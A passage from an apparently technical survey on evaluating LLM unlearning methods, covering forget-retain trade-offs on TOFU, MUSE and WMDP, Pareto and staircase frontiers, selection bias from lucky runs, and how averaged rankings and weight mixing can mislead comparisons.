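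Real users may ask about forgotten and retained material in the same request, so Thaker and colleagues joined pairs of TOFU questions, one about an author to be forgotten and one about an author to be retained. On their example pair, a retrained reference model invented an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly. A model trained to refuse forget-set questions refused the whole request. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget-set questions, failed to flag the pair and answered both, revealing the forgotten author. The refusal-trained model and ECO had both scored well on retain questions asked alone, but they did much worse when the same questions were paired. Gradient ascent scored lower on the retain questions alone, but its score hardly changed when they were paired.

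A second experiment replaced one randomly chosen wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in WMDP's forget data. It excluded questions with "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been correct. The change should make a question easier if anything, and the original model's accuracy generally rose. The accuracy of the model unlearned with RMU fell by 28% across MMLU and by nearly 30% in college biology. A version of RMU with additional training against attacks scored below chance in every category tested.

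Later work has made such tests more systematic. Hu and colleagues built joined questions for four benchmarks and replaced the single term with lists of keywords from each forget set. Existing methods did much worse on these questions than on the original benchmarks, and simple methods such as gradient ascent often matched or beat newer ones. *RA²* (2026) adds a paired test that puts either a neutral cue or one that touches on hazardous biology before the same harmless question. A model unlearned with RMU scored 56.4% on ordinary MMLU, 50.0% on the questions with a hazardous cue and 29.4% on MMLU questions that followed an example from WMDP. The paper's own method scored 56.6%, 56.2% and 43.0% on the same three tests.

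Some of these tests are artificial. Few people ask an algebra question in which one of the options is a virus, and a developer may not care if the model does worse on a harmless question right after a hazardous one. The test with the cue is closer to ordinary use, since hospital pharmacists and biosafety officers often mention dangerous organisms. For every test, the evaluator should also run the original model on the modified questions, as Thaker and colleagues did, because longer or stranger questions can lower any model's score.

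### TRIAGE and the limits of measuring change

Another approach is to look inside the model. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, divide the test text into three parts: the forget set, adjacent text from the same field that the model should keep, and generic text from Wikipedia. For each part, they measure how sensitive the model's prediction error is to each of its weights, using the squared gradient averaged over the text. If F is the list of these sensitivities before unlearning and F′ the list afterwards, the shift is

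‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖,

which they express as a percentage. They then assign each unlearned model to the first of four classes that fits:

- *No-op*: all three shifts are below 1.5%.
- *Globally destructive*: the shift on generic text is above 1% and at least three-quarters of the larger of the other two.
- *Partially localised*: the shift on adjacent text is smaller than on the forget set.
- *Collateral dominant*: the shift on adjacent text is at least as large as on the forget set.

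They compared the shifts with ordinary test results, using WMDP questions for the forget set and MMLU's virology, college biology and computer security questions for adjacent knowledge. Here are five of the 12 methods they tested on a Llama model with eight billion parameters:

| Method and class | Shift: forget / adjacent / generic | Relative fall in accuracy: forget / adjacent |
|---|---|---|
| Obliviate (no-op) | 0.08% / 0.08% / 0.93% | 0.6% / 0.0% |
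| RMU (partially localised) | 7.05% / 6.04% / 0.24% | 48.4% / 27.9% |
| NPO (collateral dominant) | 6.06% / 12.24% / 1.85% | 29.4% / 16.4% |
| DPO, a form of preference optimisation (collateral dominant) | 7.60% / 17.82% / 0.22% | 9.3% / 6.6% |
| Gradient difference (globally destructive) | 2.81% / 4.69% / 11.40% | 55.1% / 59.0% |

The three-way split is useful even without the internal measure. For instance, RMU's 27.9% fall on adjacent questions is nearly half the 59% fall of a model that had completely collapsed. Ataee and Triantafillou didn't correct for chance, so the raw figure understates the damage.

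The classes are less certain. RMU's shifts on the forget set and on adjacent text have overlapping error margins (7.05 ± 0.32 and 6.04 ± 1.19), so the difference that puts it in the partially localised class may be due to chance. The class also depends on the model, since RMU is collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B and a no-op on Qwen3-32B.

A more basic limit is that TRIAGE measures how much the model changed, not how much ability it lost. DPO moved the model more than twice as far on adjacent text as on the forget set, yet accuracy on adjacent questions fell by only 6.6%. Across the 12 methods, the gap between the forget and adjacent shifts was almost uncorrelated with the corresponding gap in accuracy (r = −0.13). Ataee and Triantafillou suggest that either the internal change has no immediate effect on behaviour or the questions fail to detect real damage.

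Their perplexity results favour the second explanation for DPO and NPO. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text, and if it doubles, the model gives each token on average half the probability it did before. On generic text, perplexity hardly changed under either method. On adjacent text, it rose by a factor of about 10²⁸ under DPO and 10³⁰ under NPO, which a fluency check on Wikipedia text alone would have missed. A model that assigns such low probability to ordinary biology prose is unlikely to write any, although it can still answer most of the four-option questions it could answer before.

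### Scores above the original

Utility scores can also overstate retained capability. Shkabrii and colleagues compared methods on TOFU and found that NPO and UNDIAL (which trains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions) scored above the original model on utility. Both methods train on retain-set answers during unlearning, and TOFU's utility test includes questions from the same retain set, so the models had already trained on part of the test.

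The gain can hide a real loss, because three of the nine scores in TOFU's harmonic mean come from the retain set. In an invented example, the original model scores 0.60 on all nine, so its utility is 0.60. After unlearning, the three retain-set scores rise to 0.80 and the other six, on real authors and world facts, fall to 0.55. Utility is now

9/(3/0.80 + 6/0.55) = 0.61,

which is higher than before, even though the model got worse at everything it hadn't practised.

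Shkabrii and colleagues cap utility, which stops a method from earning extra credit, but the model in the example would still receive the full score. Testing on material the method didn't train on is a better remedy. MUSE does this with questions about retain-set texts withheld from unlearning. Reporting the nine TOFU scores separately also helps.

If no held-out questions exist, the evaluator can train the original model on the retain set for the same number of steps, without the forgetting term, and use the result as a second baseline. None of these sources prescribes this control, but it separates the effect of extra practice from the effect of forgetting. If the unlearned model scores 0.61 and this baseline scores 0.68, forgetting has lowered the unlearned model's score, whatever the original model scored. The original model should still define a retained capability of 1, since it is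 the model that users had before.

### A minimum set of measures

No single test covers general ability, adjacent knowledge and the ability to write coherent text, and each of them can collapse while another looks fine. The following set is a recommendation that no source prescribes in this form:

| Measure | Test | Score relative to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| General | MMLU or a similar test, with the lowest-scoring subjects listed | (r − c)/(r₀ − c) |
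| Adjacent | Held-out questions from the same field as the forget set, some of which mention its names and terms | (r − c)/(r₀ − c) |
| Fluency | Perplexity on generic text and on adjacent text | Original perplexity ÷ new perplexity |

The adjacent test takes the most work, because the evaluator usually has to build it. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) builds one from a graph of linked facts. For each forgotten fact, it draws 30 others from within three links, leaving out any that someone could use to reconstruct the forgotten fact. This method suits facts about people and places. For hazardous knowledge, a specialist could write questions that a student or a doctor might ask. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts a harmless question as evidence of damage only if the original model answered it correctly, so that gaps that existed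 before unlearning aren't counted as damage.

The test should have several hundred questions, because correcting for chance magnifies random error. With 100 four-choice questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the original model scores 60%, which is only 35 points above chance, the error in retained capability is about 0.14. With 400 questions, that error falls to about 0.07. Open questions with hard-to-guess answers avoid most of this problem, although someone has to grade them. They also test whether the model can still put its knowledge into words, which seems worth checking given the perplexity figures for DPO.

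It is better to draw a separate plot for each measure, with the same suppression scores on the horizontal axis, than to average the measures into one number for the vertical axis. In the RMU example, averaging 0.97 for MMLU with 0.03 for virology gives 0.50, which is far from both scores. With separate plots, a reader who needs a model for medical work can look at the plot for adjacent capabilities, and a reader who needs it for writing code can look at the one for general capabilities.

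## Varying the strength and drawing the frontier

After settling on an attacker and two measures, the evaluator runs each method at many strengths and plots the results. No source prescribes the whole procedure, but these steps combine what the more careful studies do:

1. List every strength setting of every method, and vary each from a value that hardly changes the model to one that reaches the target.
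2. Give every method the same number of runs.
3. Keep the scores of every run, including the failures.
4. For each method, discard the dominated runs, which another run beats on one axis without losing on the other.
5. Plot the runs that remain, and mark the original model and the target.

### Settings, budgets and dominated runs

Most methods have a learning rate, a number of training steps and some settings of their own. For SimNPO, a variant of NPO, *EvoMU* (2026) searches over five settings: the learning rate, the sharpness of the forgetting term, whether to train on the retain set, how much weight to give it, and the number of passes through the data. The paper reports the scores for each combination, so readers can draw the frontier.

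Some settings take little compute to vary. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, look for features in a model's internal activations that carry the unwanted facts. Each time the model runs, they subtract these features, multiplied by a strength α. Changing α requires no new training.

The useful range of a setting can be very narrow. When *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* swept the learning rate for gradient difference, the model answered 40% of the forget questions at 3 × 10⁻⁷, 8% at 4 × 10⁻⁷ and none at 5 × 10⁻⁷. An evaluator who multiplied the learning rate by ten at each step would have missed the whole trade-off. Chew and colleagues tried four learning rates for one method, and three left accuracy on the forget set essentially unchanged after eight passes.

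The budget should be equal because a method tuned with more runs has more chances of a good result. Singh and colleagues tried five learning rates for RMU but only two each for gradient difference and their own method, JensUn, which trains the model to answer forget questions with "No idea". With an equal number of runs, researchers can test fewer values of each setting for a method that has many settings. That seems fair, since anyone who deploys the method faces the same search. Runs also differ in computing time, so a paper should report that too.

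Singh and colleagues published every run of a second sweep, in which they varied the weight on the retain set. Here are the results for two of the methods, with the dominated runs marked:

| Method | Retain weight | Forget questions answered | MMLU | Dominated by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.5 | 0% | 58.4% | |
| Gradient difference | 0.6 | 5% | 57.4% | 0.5 and 0.7 |
| Gradient difference | 0.7 | 4% | 59.5% | |
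| Gradient difference | 0.8 | 8% | 59.6% | |
| Gradient difference | 0.95 | 16% | 60.3% | |
| Gradient difference | 0.98 | 67% | 60.1% | 0.95 |
| JensUn | 0.5 | 0% | 58.6% | |
| JensUn | 1.0 | 1% | 58.2% | 0.5 |
| JensUn | 2.0 | 2% | 59.5% | |
| JensUn | 3.0 | 38% | 59.8% | |
| JensUn | 5.0 | 48% | 59.8% | 3.0 |

The original model answered 76% of the forget questions and scored 59.6% on MMLU. Four of the 11 runs are not on either frontier, and the frontiers for JensUn and gradient difference cross. JensUn keeps more MMLU accuracy (59.5% against 58.4%) if the developer allows the model to answer at most 2% of the forget questions, while gradient difference keeps more if the limit is 8% or higher. With about 5,000 MMLU questions, the standard error is about 0.7 points, so chance could explain most of these gaps.

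Win rate, another utility measure in the same sweep, separates the methods clearly. It is the share of comparisons in which a judge model prefers the unlearned model's answer to the original's, counting ties as half, and it should stay near 0.5. JensUn's win rate was between 0.48 and 0.52, while gradient difference's never rose above 0.31. Each utility measure needs its own frontier because a run that is dominated on one measure may not be dominated on another.

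The dominated runs are worth leaving on the plot as faint dots because they show how bad a result someone might get without careful tuning, although this suggestion does not come from any of the sources. For deletion requests, the horizontal axis should show closeness to the retrained reference, such as 1 − |s − 1|, where s is the suppression. Otherwise, step 4 would favour runs that forget too much.

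### The largest sweep

In the fullest example of such a study, published in November 2026, Shkabrii and colleagues compared seven methods on eight benchmarks, including TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. The search covered about 2,400 settings, an average of about 43 for each method on each benchmark. It took roughly 2,000 hours on H100 GPUs, or about 50 minutes per setting.

The computing time for a sweep depends heavily on the benchmark. On the smallest TOFU task, one run of PINT took six seconds of training and about a minute and a half of testing, so 40 settings would take little more than an hour on one processor. On MUSE's Harry Potter books, a single NPO run took two hours on two processors, so 40 settings would take 160 processor-hours. A group with little computing power can therefore run a full sweep on TOFU and a small fixed number of runs on a larger benchmark. Attacking every model adds to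 the computing time.

Within each benchmark, all methods used the same model, data, batch size, training length and random seed. Shkabrii and colleagues started from each method's published settings and extended the ranges in both directions until they included runs that barely changed the model and runs that reached the target. They added values in between where a small change in a setting changed the scores a lot. They set an equal budget of nine runs per method on only one benchmark, a test with poisoned training data.

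On MUSE's news task, every method lost at least a third of its utility before it answered questions about the articles as poorly as the retrained reference. A paper that reported one setting per method could not have shown this, because a better setting might have existed. Shkabrii and colleagues then measured suppression on the same runs by testing whether the model could still reproduce the articles word for word. The exact wording was apparently much easier to remove than the facts, since PINT matched the retrained reference on this measure with 91% of its utility left, gradient ascent with 83% and RMU with 68%.

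The poison test measures whether unlearning methods can remove the traces that 48 altered texts left in a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Martin Pawelczyk, who also co-proposed PINT, and Sebastian Bordt had added random noise to the numerical form of these texts during training. The noise leaves a faint trace in the model, which anyone who knows the noise can detect from the model's gradients. The test needs no retrained reference model, because its statistics are already known for noise that wasn't used in training. PINT made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's utility, measured by perplexity on ordinary text. The best of the other six methods kept 63%.

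Shkabrii and colleagues designed the winning method, PINT, so it is reasonable to ask whether it got better treatment. It is reassuring that the largest gap appeared on the benchmark with equal budgets and that PINT did not win everywhere, though on six of the eight benchmarks it had the best trade-off or came within 1% of it. But the sweep leaves out some of the work that went into PINT. Shkabrii and colleagues also tested several versions of its statistical component on TOFU, and some poor choices prevented nearly all forgetting. The inventors of the other methods presumably made similar choices, but perhaps not for these models and tasks. The code is public, so another group could repeat the comparison.

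Most of the frontiers also assume a weak attacker, one who asks ordinary questions or gives the model the start of a passage. To test a stronger attacker, Shkabrii and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the forgotten words from the model's internal activations. It recovered the fewest words from PINT, but they tried it at only one setting of each method, so the result doesn't show how the whole frontier would move under that attack.

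### Why straight lines mislead

In some fields, it is legitimate to join the points on the plot with straight lines. Suppose one spam filter catches 60% of spam and blocks 2% of genuine mail, and another catches 90% and blocks 10%. Sending each message to one of the two filters with equal probability catches 75% of spam and blocks 6% of genuine mail on average, which is halfway between them. Changing the probabilities can produce any other point on the line between them.

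The same trick fails for unlearned models, because an attacker can choose which model to use. Take two invented models:

| | Suppression | Retained capability |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Model B | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Halfway along the line | 0.70 | 0.775 |
| Random mixture, attacker who asks repeatedly | about 0.40 | 0.775 |

A company could send each question to A or B with equal probability. Ordinary users would get an average capability of 0.775. But someone who asks the same question ten times has a 99.9% chance of reaching A at least once. They still have to recognise A's answer, which is easy if A gives the same answer each time while B refuses or makes up a different one. Against this attacker, the mixture suppresses no more than A does and is less useful, so A dominates it. If the company publishes the weights of both models, the attacker can use A directly.

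An agency that released two noisy versions of the same survey file would have a similar problem. If each version had independent noise with variance λ², a snooper could average the two and reduce the noise variance to λ²/2.

A line can also stand for a guess about settings that nobody tried. The learning-rate examples show how risky this is, since the scores can change abruptly between neighbouring values. A safer way to draw the frontier is as a staircase. If run i has suppression sᵢ and retained capability rᵢ, then the height of the frontier at suppression s is

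F(s) = max{rᵢ : sᵢ ≥ s}.

At each level of suppression, the staircase shows the best capability of any run that suppresses at least that much. Shkabrii and colleagues define their frontiers this way. Suppose a third model has a suppression of 0.80 and a retained capability of 0.85. At a suppression of 0.90 the staircase gives 0.60, because only Model B suppresses that much, whereas a straight line between the two models would give 0.725. The staircase may understate what the method can do, but some run matched or exceeded every point on it. If a step is too wide to be informative, the evaluator should run more settings inside it, as both Shkabrii and colleagues and Zehavi and colleagues did where their results changed quickly.

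### Lucky runs

The frontier consists of the best results, and some of those are best by luck. Suppose 50 settings all have a true utility of 0.90, and each is measured with a standard error of 0.01, as on a test with 900 questions. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 50 scores will be about 0.92 on average. With 10 settings it would be about 0.915, and with 200 about 0.927. A method given more runs than another therefore has an advantage even if its extra runs are no better.

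In practice the errors are partly shared, because all the models answer the same questions. If the questions happen to be easy, every score rises, which doesn't affect the choice between settings. The bias from picking the best run is therefore smaller than in the example, but the whole frontier may be too high.

This could matter in the poison test, whose detectability score is an average over only 48 texts. If the texts are independent, a model with no trace of the noise would still typically score about 0.08 above or below zero. Shkabrii and colleagues tested each run every 25 steps, and their reported running times imply about 200 steps per run, so each method had around 72 checkpoints for drawing its frontier. Some checkpoints may have reached zero early by luck. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 91% and 63%, but the 91% may be slightly too high.

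The remedy is to choose the runs on one set of questions and measure them again on another. Chew and colleagues keep the two steps apart by choosing settings and checkpoints from training results only, using the average score on the retain set minus the average score on the forget set. That rule selects a single point, but the same separation works for a whole frontier:

- Split the forget questions and the retain questions into two halves. The model still unlearns the whole forget set, and only the scoring is split.
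- Use the first half to find the runs that no other run of the same method dominates.
- Score those runs on the second half and plot the new scores.

Some of the chosen runs will be dominated on the second half. It is better to leave them on the plot, because discarding them would again favour runs that scored well by chance. No source describes this procedure for unlearning, but it follows from the ordinary practice of testing a model on data not used to tune it.

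Testing on new questions doesn't remove luck in training. Two runs with the same settings but different random seeds process the data in a different order and produce different models. If a developer releases the model from a lucky seed, that model really is better, but the improvement due to luck shouldn't be credited to the method, because the next person to use the method will get another seed.

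The size of this effect varies. For one configuration, *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a spread of about 0.01 between seeds on each of four scores. When Shkabrii and colleagues removed cybersecurity knowledge from a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the forget questions averaged 27.6% over three seeds, with a spread of 0.9 percentage points. Their large sweep used a single seed, so its frontiers have no error bars. Zehavi and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with five seeds, estimated each curve at the same set of points and plotted the average with error bars.

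The evaluator can avoid such estimates by instead drawing one staircase for each seed and comparing their heights at each level of suppression. Suppose that at a suppression of 0.80, five seeds give retained capabilities of 0.85, 0.88, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91. The middle value, 0.89, is a point on the *median attainment surface*, which separates results that at least half of the seeds reached from those that fewer reached. The evaluator draws this line across the plot and shades the band from the lowest staircase to the highest. If one seed never reaches a suppression of 0.80, it counts as the lowest and the median still exists, whereas an average would require inventing a number for that seed.

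Repeating 50 settings with five seeds takes 250 runs. If that takes too much compute, the evaluator can repeat only the runs on the frontier. Repeating six such runs with four new seeds each adds 24 runs. The evaluator should then leave each original run out of the band, because it was picked for its good score. Repeating only the frontier runs may miss a setting whose first run scored poorly by chance, so it makes sense to also repeat a few runs that fell just short of the frontier.

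### Loose claims of Pareto optimality

A result is *Pareto-optimal* if no available alternative dominates it. This is a weak condition, which the original model usually meets because nothing else retains as much capability. Even a ruined model can be Pareto-optimal if nothing else suppresses as much. Whether a result is Pareto-optimal also depends on which alternatives and measures the comparison includes.

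*ShadowBench* applies the term to the single checkpoint that it selects for each method. That checkpoint must have stopped naming the target and must not have collapsed, but another checkpoint could still dominate it, so these tests don't justify the label. The full title of *RULE* (2025), which trains a model by reinforcement learning to refuse questions about the forget set, says that the method "Achieves Forget-Retain Pareto Optimality". The evidence is that it had the largest area under its trade-off curve among the methods compared, and that its best points lay near an ideal line. These results show that it beat those methods on that summary, but they don't rule out a better trade-off.

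*Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) states that any unlearning method lies on a Pareto frontier. The sweep by Singh and colleagues is a counterexample, since four of the 11 runs in the table above were worse than another run of the same method. Liu and colleagues also count a choice of training data as a Pareto improvement if it strengthens forgetting "without disproportionate loss of retention", whereas the usual definition allows no loss of retention.

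Zhou and colleagues make a more testable claim, that adding their technique, GU, to existing methods "Delivers Pareto Improvements". GU removes the part of each forgetting update that would change the model's error on retained data. Under that heading, they compare eight methods with and without GU, mostly at one setting each. In their appendix, they count 72 combinations of method, model size and forget set on TOFU. None of four scores got worse in 29 of these, while in the other 43 some improved and others got worse.

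Noise could have made that count too high or too low. In one case, three scores rose and the fourth worsened by 0.001, far less than the spread between seeds. If each score were independent and equally likely to rise or fall, only about one combination in 16 would show no decline. The result of 29 in 72 is therefore good evidence that GU often helps, but not that it improves the trade-off every time.

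When a method is tested at only one setting with GU and one without, GU may also just be making the method gentler. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, a weighted form of gradient ascent reduced both the forget score and MMLU to about chance. After Zhou and colleagues added GU, MMLU returned to 55.0%, close to the original model's 58.5%, but accuracy on the forget questions also rose, from 24.6% to 38.2%, compared with 44.5% for the original model. Corrected for chance, the model kept 90% of its capability at a suppression of only 0.32. The unmodified method might have done the same at a lower learning rate, and checking this would require a sweep of both versions.

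Singh and colleagues have better grounds for writing that JensUn "lies on the Pareto front", because they varied the retain weight for each method. Even so, the table above shows that gradient difference with a weight of 0.95 dominates two of JensUn's five runs on MMLU. The paper's plots also leave out accuracy on retain questions. When neither model answered any forget questions, gradient difference scored 58.9% on retain questions and JensUn scored 49.2%. Most of this lead seems to come from gradient difference training on the answers to those questions. On 100 retain questions that neither method had trained on, gradient difference scored 48.8% and JensUn scored 50.4%.

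Readers can check a claim that specifies the comparison, such as "None of the 300 runs of the other six methods dominates this setting on WMDP accuracy and MMLU." If the evaluator repeated the runs with several seeds, they should also report how many seeds the claim held for.

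## Comparing methods without hiding the trade-off

A paper that compares many methods usually ends with a ranking, and a ranking needs one number per method. Dorna and colleagues published two rankings of the same eight unlearned models, and the model in last place in one is in first place in the other. They had tried up to 27 settings of each method on TOFU and kept one model per method. Each model has the forgetting and privacy scores described earlier and a utility score relative to the original model. One ranking uses the harmonic mean of all three scores, and the other leaves out privacy:

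| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Mean with privacy | Mean without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 (1st) | 0.49 (6th) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 (2nd) | 0.53 (5th) |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 (3rd) | 0.40 (7th) |
| AltPO (trains the model to prefer invented answers) | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 (joint 4th) | 0.76 (2nd) |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 (joint 4th) | 0.69 (4th) |
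| IdkNLL (trains the model to answer "I don't know") | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 (joint 4th) | 0.14 (8th) |
| IdkDPO (trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the real answer) | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 (7th) | 0.71 (3rd) |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 (8th) | 0.87 (1st) |
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The harmonic mean of n scores is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For gradient difference, this gives

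3/(1/0.97 + 1/0.003 + 1/0.79) = 0.009

with privacy and

2/(1/0.97 + 1/0.79) = 0.87

without it. The same arithmetic reproduces the other methods' published means to within rounding.

The exception is the retrained reference, for which Dorna and colleagues print 0.58 in both rankings. Without privacy, its forgetting and utility scores have a mean of 0.47. The 0.58 is its mean with privacy included, probably copied into the other ranking by mistake. With the corrected figure, six of the eight methods rank above a model that never saw the data to be forgotten. That ranking makes no sense for a deletion request, where the retrained reference is the target.

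The rankings also depend on how each method's model was chosen. Dorna and colleagues picked the model with the best harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, leaving out the privacy scores. The ranking without privacy therefore uses the same rule as the selection, while the ranking with privacy adds a measure that nobody tuned for. A gentler setting of NPO might have forgotten less and scored much better on privacy, but it would not have been selected under this rule. SimNPO may even have benefited from its low scores on the rule. None of its settings scored above 0.49, and the one selected happened to be close to the reference.

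### What an average assumes

The harmonic mean of three scores can never exceed three times the lowest one. Gradient difference's privacy score of 0.003 therefore limits its mean to 0.009, however well it does on the other two. AltPO, NPO and IdkDPO all have privacy scores of about 0.06, so their means can't exceed about 0.18, and their order depends mostly on digits lost to rounding in the table.

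The harmonic mean also determines how much forgetting counts relative to utility, and this weighting changes with the scores. If x is forgetting and y is utility, a small gain in forgetting raises the mean (y/x)² times as much as an equal gain in utility. In the ranking without privacy, this ratio is about 10 for SimNPO, which scores 0.32 on forgetting and 1.00 on utility, and about 0.7 for gradient difference, which scores 0.97 and 0.79. A developer would be unlikely to choose such different weights for the two models on purpose.

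An arithmetic mean has a constant exchange rate, but it ranks the methods differently. Dorna and colleagues modelled their procedure on the SemEval-2025 competition on unlearning. Its organisers, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), ranked entries by the arithmetic mean of three scores: one for the forget and retain tasks, one for membership inference, and accuracy on MMLU. Under the arithmetic mean of the three scores in the table above, SimNPO stays first with 0.65, but gradient difference rises from last to second with 0.59.

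Statisticians have used a similar average to compare ways of protecting survey data. *A Quantitative Comparison of Disclosure Control Methods for Microdata* (Domingo-Ferrer and Torra, 2001) gives disclosure risk and information loss equal weight, and a lower average is better. A file with a risk of 45 and a loss of 5 therefore ties with one that has a risk of 5 and a loss of 45. An agency with medical records might be able to publish only the second file, while a researcher might find only the first useful.

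An arithmetic mean also gives credit to a model that has unlearned nothing. TOFU's original model has a forgetting score of 0 and a utility of 1, so the arithmetic mean of the two, leaving out privacy, is 0.50, nearly the same as IdkNLL's 0.51 and UNDIAL's 0.53. The harmonic mean avoids this problem because it gives the original model a score of 0.

Adjusting the weights doesn't solve the problem either. Take three invented models:

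| Model | Suppression | Retained capability |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Middle | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Strong | 1.00 | 0.60 |

No model dominates another. Suppose an evaluator ranks them by w × suppression + (1 − w) × retained capability. The gentle model beats the middle one whenever w is below 0.40, and the strong model beats it whenever w is above 0.33, so the middle model never comes first. Yet only the middle model would suit a developer who needs suppression of at least 0.65 and retained capability of at least 0.70. It loses because a weighted average effectively compares models against the straight line between the other two, and the middle model lies just below that line. As the previous section explained, nobody can deploy the points on such a line.

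### Dominance

Comparing models by dominance does not require weighting forgetting against utility. Four of the eight models in Dorna and colleagues' table are undominated on these two scores: gradient difference, AltPO, NPO and SimNPO. RMU, UNDIAL and IdkNLL are each clearly worse than at least one other model on both scores. IdkDPO is a closer call, because AltPO beats it on forgetting but only ties with it on utility, and another decimal place could break the tie.

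Including privacy makes RMU undominated as well, because SimNPO, the only model with a better privacy score, forgets less. That leaves five of the eight models undominated.

Dominance eliminates fewer models as the number of measures grows. If eight models had random, unrelated scores, an average of 2.7 would be undominated on two measures and 4.5 on three. Dorna and colleagues' comparison uses ten metrics. If eight models had random, unrelated scores on ten metrics, the chance that a given model beats another on all of them would be 1 in 1,024, and in about 95% of comparisons no model would dominate any other. An evaluator who wants to use dominance therefore has to choose a few measures that matter for the purpose.

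Whether a higher or lower score counts as better on each measure also has to fit the purpose. If more forgetting always counts as better, both SimNPO and NPO dominate the retrained reference on forgetting and utility (NPO only because its rounded utility score ties with the reference's). For a deletion request, the evaluator should measure how close a model's forgetting score is to the reference's. Dividing each forgetting score by the reference's 0.31 gives the suppression s, and the closeness is 1 − |s − 1|, as in the previous section. SimNPO then scores 0.97, UNDIAL 0.87 and RMU 0.48, and the rest score 0.32 or less. SimNPO also has the highest privacy and utility scores, so it dominates all seven other models, and the evaluator can rank it first without averaging the measures.

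If the aim is to keep knowledge from users, more forgetting is better, and the four undominated models remain candidates. Gradient difference forgets the most but loses 21% of its utility, while NPO forgets about half as much and loses 1%. Much of the disagreement between the two published rankings therefore comes from combining two aims in one table. But both conclusions apply only to the eight selected models. A fair comparison for deletion requests would select each method's model by closeness to the reference from the start.

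### Matching retained capability

If two methods retain the same capability, the evaluator only has to compare their suppression. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, bring every method to about the same capability after unlearning, by averaging the unlearned model's weights with the original's. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ for the unlearned ones, the mixed model has the weights

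(1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ.

The mixed model is the original model at α = 0 and the fully unlearned one at α = 1. The comparison uses the largest α at which the mixed model keeps a set share of the original's score on retained data, 95% for Phi-1.5 and 90% for Llama-2-7B. Because the score falls fairly steadily as α rises, repeatedly halving the range can find this value. Each step requires testing a model but not training one.

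They considered matching the methods by tuning their settings instead, but found that models reacted too abruptly to changes and every new setting required another training run.

They measured both retained and forgotten text by extraction strength, which is high if the model can complete a text after seeing little of it. These are the results for four methods on Llama-2-7B, after unlearning 5% of TOFU's authors:

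| Method | Unmixed: retained | Unmixed: forgotten | Mixed: retained | Mixed: forgotten | Share of original retained score after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.83 | 0.77 | – | – | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 94% |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original on the retain set | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 87% |
| NPO | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 87% |
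| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 86% |

Before mixing, three of the four methods forget everything, while NPO appears to forget the least and retain the most capability. After mixing, gradient ascent has forgotten almost nothing. NPO regains much of its lost capability with almost no increase in recall of the forgotten text, so the unmixed model understates what NPO can do.

The match is only approximate. The target was 90%, but gradient ascent retains 94% and RMU 86%, which gives RMU an advantage. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the search returns the last mixture it tested, even if that mixture missed the target, which may explain the shortfalls. The difference is too small to account for the gap between gradient ascent and NPO, but it could change the result of a closer comparison. An evaluator should return the last mixture that passed and report its actual score.

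A more serious problem is that mixing only compares points on the straight path from the original model to one particular unlearned model. Running the method more gently might produce a better model at the same capability. For example, when Wang and colleagues stopped the penalised version of gradient ascent early and then mixed, the retained score rose from 0.72 to 0.79 and the forgotten score fell from 0.10 to 0.02. The new model was better on both scores, although both models had gone through the same matching procedure.

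The settings before mixing can also change the order of the methods. Wang and colleagues picked one retain weight per method for all their main TOFU comparisons, and published the results for the other weights. The table below compares the two choices on the same 5% task:

| Method | Forgotten score at the chosen weight | Lowest forgotten score at any weight tried |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with the drift penalty | 0.095 (1st) | 0.095 (3rd) |
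| NPO | 0.110 (2nd) | 0.044 (1st) |
| Gradient difference | 0.339 (3rd) | 0.090 (2nd) |

All six models keep between 87% and 91% of the original's retained score. Choosing the best weight separately for each task favours runs that scored well by chance, so the right-hand column isn't necessarily fairer. But matching clearly doesn't remove the need for a sweep.

Dorna and colleagues raise a different objection, that Wang and colleagues use extraction strength for everything. Extraction strength was the most reliable measure in both groups' tests, but it can't detect over-forgetting that compromises privacy or check whether the model still writes fluently about the forgotten subject. Dorna and colleagues also note that nobody has settled whether to use different measures for selecting and ranking models, and concede that their own benchmark has these problems to a lesser degree.

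An evaluator who has already run a sweep can match methods without mixing, by reading the result off the frontier. If run i has suppression sᵢ and retained capability rᵢ, the best suppression at a capability of at least r is

S(r) = max{sᵢ : rᵢ ≥ r}.

This uses only models that the method produced. Mixing is still useful for someone else's published model when the training code or the computing power for a sweep isn't available. A mixture can also count as one more strength setting, because a developer can deploy the mixed model. In that case, every method should get the same number of mixtures, and their scores should be plotted with the other runs.

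### More than one floor

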